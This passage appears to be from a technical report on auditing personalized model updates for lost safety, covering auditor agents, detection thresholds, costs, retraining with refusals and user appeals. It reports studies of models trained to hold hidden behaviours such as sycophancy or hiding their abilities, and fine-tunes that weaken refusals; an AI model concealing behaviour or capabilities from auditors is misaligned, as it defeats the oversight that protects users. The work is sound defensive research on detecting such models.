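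The 52-point gap probably arises because the auditor's scores bunch together. With all the tools, a threshold of 9 flagged 56.2% of the audits of harmful models and one in 100 audits of harmless models. If two audits of harmless models had scored 9, that threshold would have exceeded the 1% limit, and the provider would have had to require a 10, which the auditor seems to have given rarely. At a 5% limit the two sets of tools performed nearly equally, and both had an AUC of 0.811. So one or two audits of harmless models may account for the whole gap.

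Extra tools also raised the scores of some harmless models, because an auditor with more ways to probe a model finds more small flaws. The AUC was highest, at 0.865, with the data, questions and adapted benchmark. That set also caught 45.3% with no false positives, so it is a better starting point for a provider than the full set.

A later benchmark found similar problems with a different auditor. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, and asked an agent to identify them. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, but some tools lowered it. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

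- Agents often ignored a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for having the model continue a piece of text, the agent never used it. The 58.0% came from a version that generated its own varied inputs.
- Some tools distracted them. Agents that received summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them spent those questions on suspicions taken from the summaries.
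- Agents misread good evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this plainly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

Background material can also change the result in ways that are hard to predict. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave auditors records of how a model had behaved on related tests. Scores for cheating on coding tasks rose in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a 10-point scale. But a short description of the related test, without the records, produced most of the increase. An example codebase lowered the cheating scores in two pairings, and neither the records nor the codebase had a consistent effect on harmful compliance.

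A provider should therefore tell the auditor briefly what to look for instead of giving it everything available. It should also recalibrate the threshold whenever it changes the auditor's model, tools or instructions, and check that the auditor can do the work. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on the larger Opus 4 made it refuse some of the material. Slater and colleagues had to drop one auditor from their harmful-compliance results for a similar reason.

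### Pooling ten audits

An auditor may fixate on the few examples it reads, and its score for the same model varies from one audit to the next. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits and gave the conclusions to an eleventh auditor, which could open the full records and investigate further before setting the final score. They gave every auditor only the data and the ability to question both models.

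| | One audit | Ten audits and a final one |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with no false positives | 5.6% | 49.4% |
| Detection at 1% false positives | 20.3% | 50.7% |
| Detection at 5% false positives | 40.4% | 55.8% |
| AUC | 0.788 | 0.843 |

Pooling helped most where the limit on false positives was strictest, probably because the final auditor could dismiss an alarm that only one of the ten had raised.

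Combining ten audits raised the AUC from 0.788 to 0.843, a smaller improvement than ten independent audits would give. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.788 means that the average harmful and harmless scores are 1.13 standard deviations apart. Averaging ten independent scores would widen the gap to about 3.6 and raise the AUC to 0.994. The final auditor didn't simply average the scores, but the smaller improvement suggests that the ten audits mostly made the same mistakes. More audits of the same kind probably won't find a model that the auditor consistently misses.

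### One false alarm in 100

The 1% false positive rate comes from one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. Even if all those audits were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%.

The audits weren't independent, because they were 20 repeats for each of five harmless models. Repeats show how consistently the auditor treats those five, but not how it would treat a sixth. If a sixth harmless model had scored 9 in half of its 20 audits, the false positive rate at that threshold would have been 9%.

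The detection rate is also sensitive to the choice of the eight harmful models. Replacing one that the auditor always catches with one it always misses would lower the rate by 12.5 points. All eight were based on published research, and some of the highest scores were for a type of model probably described in Claude's training data, so an unfamiliar problem might be harder to find. The researchers chose each threshold using the same audits they used to measure detection, which makes the results look a little better than they would on new models.

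The main comparison still holds. Reading the data and then adapting the test did much better than the benchmark alone, and the audits show why. But a provider can't assume it would see the same 56.2% or 1% on its own service.

### Intent or effect

Some of the false positives were justified. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes tried to answer harmful requests in that language, although its answers were mostly gibberish. The model trained on insecure code for teaching also wrote insecure code, without a warning, for people who hadn't asked for it. One auditor got the Alpaca model to list ways of destroying property, a request the original model had refused.

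The study counted all of these as errors because nobody had meant any harm. But the auditor's instructions were to judge effects, such as whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests and whether its answers are specific enough to be dangerous, and it judged those correctly.

Changing the labels wouldn't necessarily improve the results. Suppose the one harmless audit that scored 9 concerned a model that had become less safe. The false positives would fall to 0 of 80, but all 20 audits of that model would now count as harmful. The auditor flagged only one of them, so detection would fall from 56% to 51%.

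Personalization data is better judged by its effect on the model than by the user's intent. The pharmacist and the student with homework problems mean no harm, but either could end up with a model that refuses too little. Developers can also make a model worse without meaning to. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset of business skills Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, and that this came to light only after release. A provider may still want to know a user's intent before acting against an account, but it doesn't need to know it to decide whether an update is safe.

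### When the data reveals nothing

The auditor did worst on the harmful model whose data contained no readable evidence. When it did flag that model, it had often found a suspicious instruction in the data that was not quite the real cause.

People also have trouble judging such data. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to predict how training on various datasets would change a model's behavior. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%, although larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. A provider that sends doubtful datasets to a human reviewer shouldn't expect the reviewer to find the problem just by reading them.

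One remedy is to turn the data into written instructions that the auditor can read. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for the instructions that would make the original model most likely to produce the dataset. An auditor then reads them and predicts what training on the dataset would do. If the best-fitting instruction were "Agree with everything the user says," the auditor would know to test for sycophancy.

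Another way to audit the tuned model is to have it describe its own behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behavior. They then trained a single adapter that makes these versions report their behavior when asked. The adapter also worked on versions it had not been trained on, so a provider could train it once and attach it to every user's model.

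Shenoy and colleagues tried this on nine harmful models that behaved normally on ordinary requests and whose data might not have revealed the problem. One of the adapter's five best guesses was right 57.8% of the time, and over five attempts it identified the problem at least once in seven of the nine models. The 57.8% isn't comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because it doesn't count false alarms, and the adapter produces many. In one test, it reported that a model was hiding its abilities in 33.0% of answers when this was true and in 15.8% when it wasn't. For now, the adapter's reports are better used as suggestions for what to test than as grounds for blocking an update.

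A detector built for one known problem can be far more accurate than a general auditor. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports over 99% accuracy for classifiers that use a model's internal state to detect one family of harmful fine-tunes. A provider could run such a detector alongside the auditor, but only for problems the provider already knows about.

### Auditing one person's update

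The small size of personal data helps in one respect, because an auditor can read every item in a set of 200 feedback items. An auditor that reads only 20 examples from a dataset of thousands has an 82% chance of missing a pattern that appears in 1% of the dataset.

Ratings are harder to audit than the demonstrations in the study by Egler and colleagues, because the auditor has to read each rating together with the request and the answer. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found that most of the leading models it used as auditors flagged nothing in a small set of harmless-looking choices that weakened refusals. The same models reliably flagged earlier sets of demonstrations.

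A provider could make the auditor's task easier by calculating the totals and including them in a short note. Otherwise, a language model that reads items one at a time may not notice that a user marked down 38 of 40 refusals. The auditor can then base its test requests on the warranted refusals that the user disliked. For the landlord, it would write new requests about reading other people's messages, plus a few on unrelated subjects.

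The threshold would have to change too. A 9 or 10 on the auditor's scale means severe and systematic failure, which often described the harmful models in the study when the auditor adapted its tests. A personal adapter whose harmful-compliance rate has risen from 2% to 6% would probably score much lower, in the same range as harmless models. Egler and colleagues say that their auditor still has difficulty with subtle, unintended losses of safety, which are the main concern in personalization. As well as using the score, a provider could directly compare harmful-compliance rates before and after the update.

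Cost is the other obstacle. An audit in which the auditor saw the data and could question the model freely cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 average for a fine-tune in the study. A personal adapter trained on 200 items should cost far less than $120, so the audit might cost more than the update. One round of audits for 10 million users would cost $10 million, and pooling ten audits per user would cost more than $100 million.

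*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that narrows its search to three tasks and then tests the model on them. Reusing stored answers from the original model cuts the audit from 2.70 hours to about 0.55 hours on one graphics chip. On a faster chip, the shorter version takes 0.21 hours, which would still add up to 2.1 million hours for 10 million users. A provider would therefore have to reserve audits for updates that faster checks flag, plus a random sample to find out what those checks miss.

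Finally, the auditor reads everything the user has supplied, including old emails and medical questions. If the provider has promised not to keep that data, the auditor may have to work from the adapter alone. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that comparing a model's internal states before and after narrow fine-tuning reveals what the training data was about. An auditor could use this comparison to choose which subjects to test, although one person's data usually covers many subjects and may leave fainter traces. An adapter can therefore reveal private information after the provider has deleted the data, so the provider should protect the adapter as carefully as the data.

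## Setting thresholds and acting on a flag

A check that wrongly flags only 1% of safe updates can still produce mostly false alarms if unsafe updates are rare. Suppose a provider makes a million personalization updates, and 1,000 of them lower safety. It audits them all with the best set of tools that Egler and colleagues tested, which had a detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, the audit would correctly flag 562 updates and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 5% of its flags would be right.

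The provider could instead start with a cheap check of how each user rates refusals, and audit only the updates that fail it. Suppose this check flags 80% of the unsafe updates and 5% of the safe ones:

| | Audit every update | Rating check, then audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 1,000,000 | 50,750 |
| Unsafe updates flagged | 562 | 450 |
| Safe updates flagged | 9,990 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 47% |
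| Unsafe updates missed | 438 | 550 |

These rates are illustrative, since the audit's rates come from only 13 models and the others are assumptions. The share of flags that are correct is especially sensitive to how common unsafe updates are. If 1% of updates lowered safety instead of 0.1%, 36% of the flags from auditing every update would be correct.

That share depends on what counts as lowering safety. In PS-Bench, every memory system made every model answer more harmful requests, so a provider that counted any increase would call most updates unsafe. The provider should first decide how large an increase matters, such as a rise of three percentage points in the harmful-compliance rate.

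The right threshold also depends on what the provider does about a flag. If a share p of flags are right, acting on them is worthwhile when

p × (cost of leaving an unsafe update in place) > (1 − p) × (cost of acting against a safe one)

When 5% of flags are right, acting on one is justified only if leaving an unsafe update in place would do at least about 18 times as much harm as acting against a safe one. That ratio falls to 1.1 when 47% are right. A flag with a 5% chance of being right could justify retraining an adapter, which the user might not notice, but it's a poor reason to suspend an account.

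### When both checks make the same mistake

The 47% figure is correct only if the two checks make their errors independently, and they may well not. A user whose model keeps refusing harmless questions will mark down many refusals, and those ratings will fail the rating check. Training on them makes the model refuse less, which may be the right change. The auditor then gets the same ratings and a more compliant model, and may flag the update too.

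If the auditor wrongly flags 5% of the safe updates that failed the rating check, instead of 1%, false alarms rise from 500 to about 2,500, and only 15% of flags are correct. In the worst case, all 9,990 of the auditor's false alarms come from users who also fail the rating check. The rating check would then save money without preventing any false alarms.

The overlap also affects how many unsafe updates the provider finds. The two checks together could flag between 362 and 562 of them. An update that weakens refusals through homework problems doesn't show up in the ratings, so the rating check would usually not send it to the auditor.

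To measure the overlap in false alarms, the provider can audit a few thousand random updates that passed the rating check and compare the flag rates. This won't reveal much about missed unsafe updates, because only 200 of the 949,250 updates that passed are unsafe. A random audit of 10,000 would include about two of them, and the auditor would probably flag one, along with 100 safe updates. The provider can measure misses better by running both checks on test adapters it already knows are less safe.

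The provider can also give honest users less reason to rate refusals poorly by training the model to refuse fewer harmless requests. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a model called SEAR to reason about harmful requests before answering. One reward encouraged it to explore the unsafe interpretation in its reasoning, up to a cap, and another encouraged a safe final answer. It also received rewards for helpful answers to harmless requests. The idea is that a model that has thought through what a request could mean doesn't need to refuse just because the request sounds dangerous.

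SEAR has only 1.5 billion parameters, but it had the best balance between safety and avoiding unwarranted refusals among the open models of its size and type that Kim and Kumar tested. It performed about as well as an earlier model with 7 billion parameters. A provider using this method should hide the reasoning from users, since it can contain harmful material.

### The cost of checking every week

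If a provider checks every user's model weekly, with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, it will wrongly flag about 41% of honest users at least once within a year (1 − 0.99^52). Monthly checks would wrongly flag about 11%. To keep the yearly figure at 1% with weekly checks, the provider would need a false positive rate of about one in 5,200 per check. Auditing 100 harmless models would not be enough to confirm a rate that low.

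Errors for the same user are probably not independent. If the check misjudges the same 1% of users every time, only those users are ever flagged, but each of them is flagged 52 times a year. The real pattern is likely to be somewhere between this and full independence.

Running the check again before acting on a flag reduces random false alarms. Two independent false alarms in a row would happen 0.01% of the time, and about 0.5% of honest users would have this happen within a year. But if misses are also independent, requiring two flags lowers the detection rate from 56% to 32%. A second run doesn't help users whom the check wrongly flags every time. For them, a person should review the flag and record the decision, so that the same evidence doesn't trigger another flag the following week.

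A fault in the check can also affect many users at once. The developer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* reported that a previously acceptable dataset now failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and suggested retrying rejected jobs in a day or two. A provider should track its overall flag rate, because a sudden jump is more likely to come from a change in the check than from thousands of users changing at once. The provider can also reduce false alarms by rechecking a model only after enough new feedback has arrived or the shared model has changed.

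### Choosing a response

If the provider can identify the items responsible, the simplest response is to drop them. The provider could remove the landlord's thumbs-down ratings on warranted refusals and still learn that he likes short answers. Dropping items doesn't work when the damage comes from many ordinary items.

When it is uncertain whether a refusal was warranted, giving the user's rating less weight works better than discarding it. If a classifier puts the chance that the refusal was warranted at 70%, the provider could count a thumbs-down at 30% of its normal weight. The provider can also reduce the weight of all thumbs ratings in training without discarding them. OpenAI still considered these ratings useful after its sycophancy failure, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

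The provider can also limit how far the whole update moves the model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, start every user from the same adapter and add a penalty for moving away from it. The strength of the penalty is

γ = (1 + αH)/K

Here K is the number of the user's examples, H is the model's uncertainty about them on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets how much that uncertainty counts. If α is 1 and H is 0.5, γ is 1.5 with one example and 0.15 with ten. With five examples, the penalty raised the win rate in a personalization test from 68.4% to 73.2%, so restraining personalization can also improve it.

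Wang and colleagues didn't measure refusals, however. Their penalty also fades as data accumulates, but the adapter on Llama-3.1-8B lost its refusals only after thousands of examples. A provider should therefore keep some safeguard against the loss of refusals, no matter how many items a user has supplied.

Holding the update makes sense while a slower check runs, because the user keeps the previous version and loses only the latest improvement. According to its page on safety checks, OpenAI may similarly delay the answer to a suspicious request in its developer service while it runs more checks, then send the answer if it passes. A hold on personalization should have a deadline, because an indefinite hold amounts to rejecting the update without explanation.

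When an unsafe update is already in use, the right response is to return to the last good version. After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

To undo the problem, the provider has to restore a version of the model saved before it was trained on the data that caused it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service saves checkpoints from a job's last three passes through the data, but all three were trained on the same dataset. For personalization, the provider should keep the last version that did well in a full comparison with the original model. It should also set aside the suspect items, because training on them again could bring the problem back.

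Asking the user helps when the answer lets the provider narrow the update. For the pharmacist, the provider could then train only on the questions about doses. Asking doesn't help with the landlord, whose complaints are mostly about warranted refusals.

### Adding examples of warranted refusals

Retraining with added refusals can protect safety without removing any of the user's data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that when refusals make up about 5% of the training data, this is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of harmful requests. Newer work shows that far fewer refusals can help, but that the wrong examples can make a model less safe.

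In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 Alpaca examples. They first compared four kinds of safety example, using 50 at a time: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers. Refusals of harmful requests worked best.

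Without safety examples, the trained model had a harm score of 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding 150 randomly chosen safety examples lowered it to 1.48, and adding 150 refusals spread evenly across types of harm lowered it to 1.19. One method achieved a 41% reduction with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of the training data (the abstract's figure of 0.05% appears to be an error). The advantage of careful selection mostly disappeared with 1,000 examples, and adding too many made the model refuse harmless requests.

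In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on seven tasks, including math, medicine and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They compared random safety examples with ones chosen to correct each model's weaknesses. The table shows average harmful-compliance rates after training.

| Safety examples added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
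|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Random, from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| Selected, from BeaverTails | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Random, from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Selected, from Aegis | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, nearly tripled Llama's rate, probably because some were poor. Random examples from Aegis did better than selected ones from BeaverTails on two of the three models, so a provider should choose its source carefully before refining the selection. It could start with human-reviewed refusals that follow its own policy.

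Zhang and colleagues select examples by comparing a good refusal with the model's own answer. They score each answer by how closely the model's internal state resembles its state on known refusals rather than on compliant answers. If the good refusal scores 0.30 and the model's own answer scores 0.28, the model would learn almost nothing from the example, but if its own answer scores −0.10, the gap is 0.40 and the example ranks high. A simpler experiment supports this method. On all three models, refusals of requests that the model had answered unsafely protected it better than refusals of requests it already refused.

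The study also found that a learning rate ten times higher generally improved the models' accuracy on their tasks but reduced their safety much more. A provider could therefore retrain a flagged adapter with a lower learning rate and more examples of refusals.

The wording of the refusals may affect how long the protection lasts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that stock refusals are easy to overwrite because they are so unlike the model's usual answers, and recommends explaining the problem with the request and redirecting the user. Users also mind such answers less than flat refusals. But longer answers aren't always better. When Zhang and colleagues chose the safety examples with the longest answers, the harmful-compliance rates of Llama and Qwen rose above 50%.

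The added refusals also need harmless lookalikes, or the model may start refusing those too. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training on harmful requests alone with training on an equal mixture of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the mixture reduced refusals of harmless lookalikes from 74–84% to 30–51%, but it raised the rate of successful attacks on one test from 2.1% to 5.1%, or from 3.1% to 7.9%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the harmful requests. For the pharmacist, good lookalikes would be the dose questions that the model had wrongly refused, each with a proper answer.

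All these studies used far more data than one person supplies. For a user with 200 items, 1% is two examples and 5% is ten. Ten examples were enough to restore refusals after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 100 harmless examples, so ten is a reasonable number to try first before testing again.

### Limits that personalization cannot change

A provider could also keep warranted refusals outside what personalization can change. Hossain and colleagues did this in CAPTURE, which gives each draft answer a score for fitting the user, r_p, and a score for risk, r_s. It sends the draft with the highest value of

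r_p − 2r_s

but only considers drafts with r_s of 0.35 or less. Suppose a harmful answer has r_p = 1.0 and r_s = 0.4, and a refusal has r_p = 0.1 and r_s = 0. The harmful answer wins on the formula, 0.2 to 0.1, but the limit excludes it. Without the limit, CAPTURE gave more harmful answers, but it also followed genuine updates to users' preferences 4 percentage points more often.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests a similar safeguard for personal reward models, using either shared safety constraints during training or a separate safety model that filters the output. Such a filter would also work with an adapter, as long as the filter is never trained on the user's data.

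The fixed limit relies on a model to score the risk, and that model will make mistakes, so some harmful answers will still get through. But the limit reduces the harm from a missed update. If it blocks three quarters of the harmful answers that an unsafe update would produce, missing that update does about a quarter as much harm. The provider can then choose a threshold with fewer false alarms.

Such a limit should have little effect on most users. CAPTURE wrongly refused 9.0% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 8.2% for the same models without personalization. The limit will affect people more if their ordinary work sounds dangerous. If a classifier wrongly labels 40% of the pharmacist's 55 unwarranted refusals as warranted, personalization can't correct those 22 refusals.

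Some professionals also need answers that the general policy rightly withholds from everyone else. In *Palette*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vaccine researcher asking about a dangerous virus. They propose that the provider check the person's credentials and then relax refusals only in the approved field, using an adapter that stays on the provider's servers. This is better than learning the exception from ratings, because the provider verifies who the user is and defines what the permission covers.

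However, relaxing refusals in one field can weaken them in another. In one test, relaxing refusals in chemistry also lowered the refusal rate in biology from 93% to 75%, so an approved exception needs a post-update test too. The provider should also make sure its other checks allow for the exception. The organization that Ayala described already had permission to change its content filters on a deployed model, but the training check still rejected its data.

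OpenAI offers a special access program for beneficial work in the life sciences. Such programs help people with credentials, but not novelists or people caring for a sick parent, who depend on the provider getting the general policy right.

### Privacy, notice and appeal

A record of how someone rates refusals can be very sensitive. It shows which risky subjects the person asked about, perhaps drugs, sex or suicide, and turns their complaints into a judgment about their attitude to safety. Removing the user's name isn't enough protection, because a model can still reveal private information in its answers, as *One Adapts to Any* warns. The paper suggests storing less about each user and deleting it sooner.

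Wang and colleagues recommend making personalization with their method optional and letting users inspect, edit or delete both their text profile and their adapters. CAPTURE lets users see, correct and delete everything in its memory, and by default it doesn't store guesses about protected attributes. A provider that measures refusal skew should give users similar access to its record of those measurements, including the labels marking which refusals were warranted.

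Storing less can also improve safety. In PS-Bench, Guo and colleagues found that the presence of explicit personal details in memory partly determined whether that memory weakened a model's refusals of harmful requests about private information.

But deleting everything makes a fair appeal difficult. Microsoft keeps only the verdict from its fine-tuning evaluations, which protects the data but leaves a reviewer little to examine unless the customer resubmits it. For personalization, a provider could keep the flagged items and test answers until the appeal period ends, then delete them. In the meantime, it should restrict access to them and use them only for appeals.

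In the notice, the provider should tell the user what it did, which items or subjects led to it, and how to object. "We did not apply your ratings of 12 refusals about medicines" gives the pharmacist something specific to dispute. The developers who complain in *Fine-tuning blocked* were given nothing this specific.

A personalization flag should also be reversible. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user of a developer's product has violated its policies, it can block that user's identifier from its models, and it says it currently can't undo the block. An irreversible block would be an unreasonable response to a personalization flag, since about half the flags are wrong even in the better version of the example. Anthropic lets people whose accounts it has banned log in to appeal, and some can also export their data or delete their account.

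A provider's existing legal procedures, including its complaint process, may not cover these decisions about personalization. For example, *Anthropic's EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under that law, which regulates online services in the European Union.

Appeals correct only a small share of mistakes, because most people don't appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals from January to June 2026. That is about one appeal for every 29 bans, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) counts 1.1 million bans and 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024, and about 4% of those appeals succeeded. These figures don't show how many bans were wrong, because people who appeal may differ from those who don't.

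If users appealed personalization flags as often as bans, the 9,990 people wrongly flagged by auditing every update would file about 350 appeals. Even if all of those succeeded, more than 9,600 mistakes would remain. The real number of appeals could be lower, since a missing update is much easier to overlook than a ban. The provider should also review a random sample of the flags that nobody appealed and use the results to adjust its threshold.
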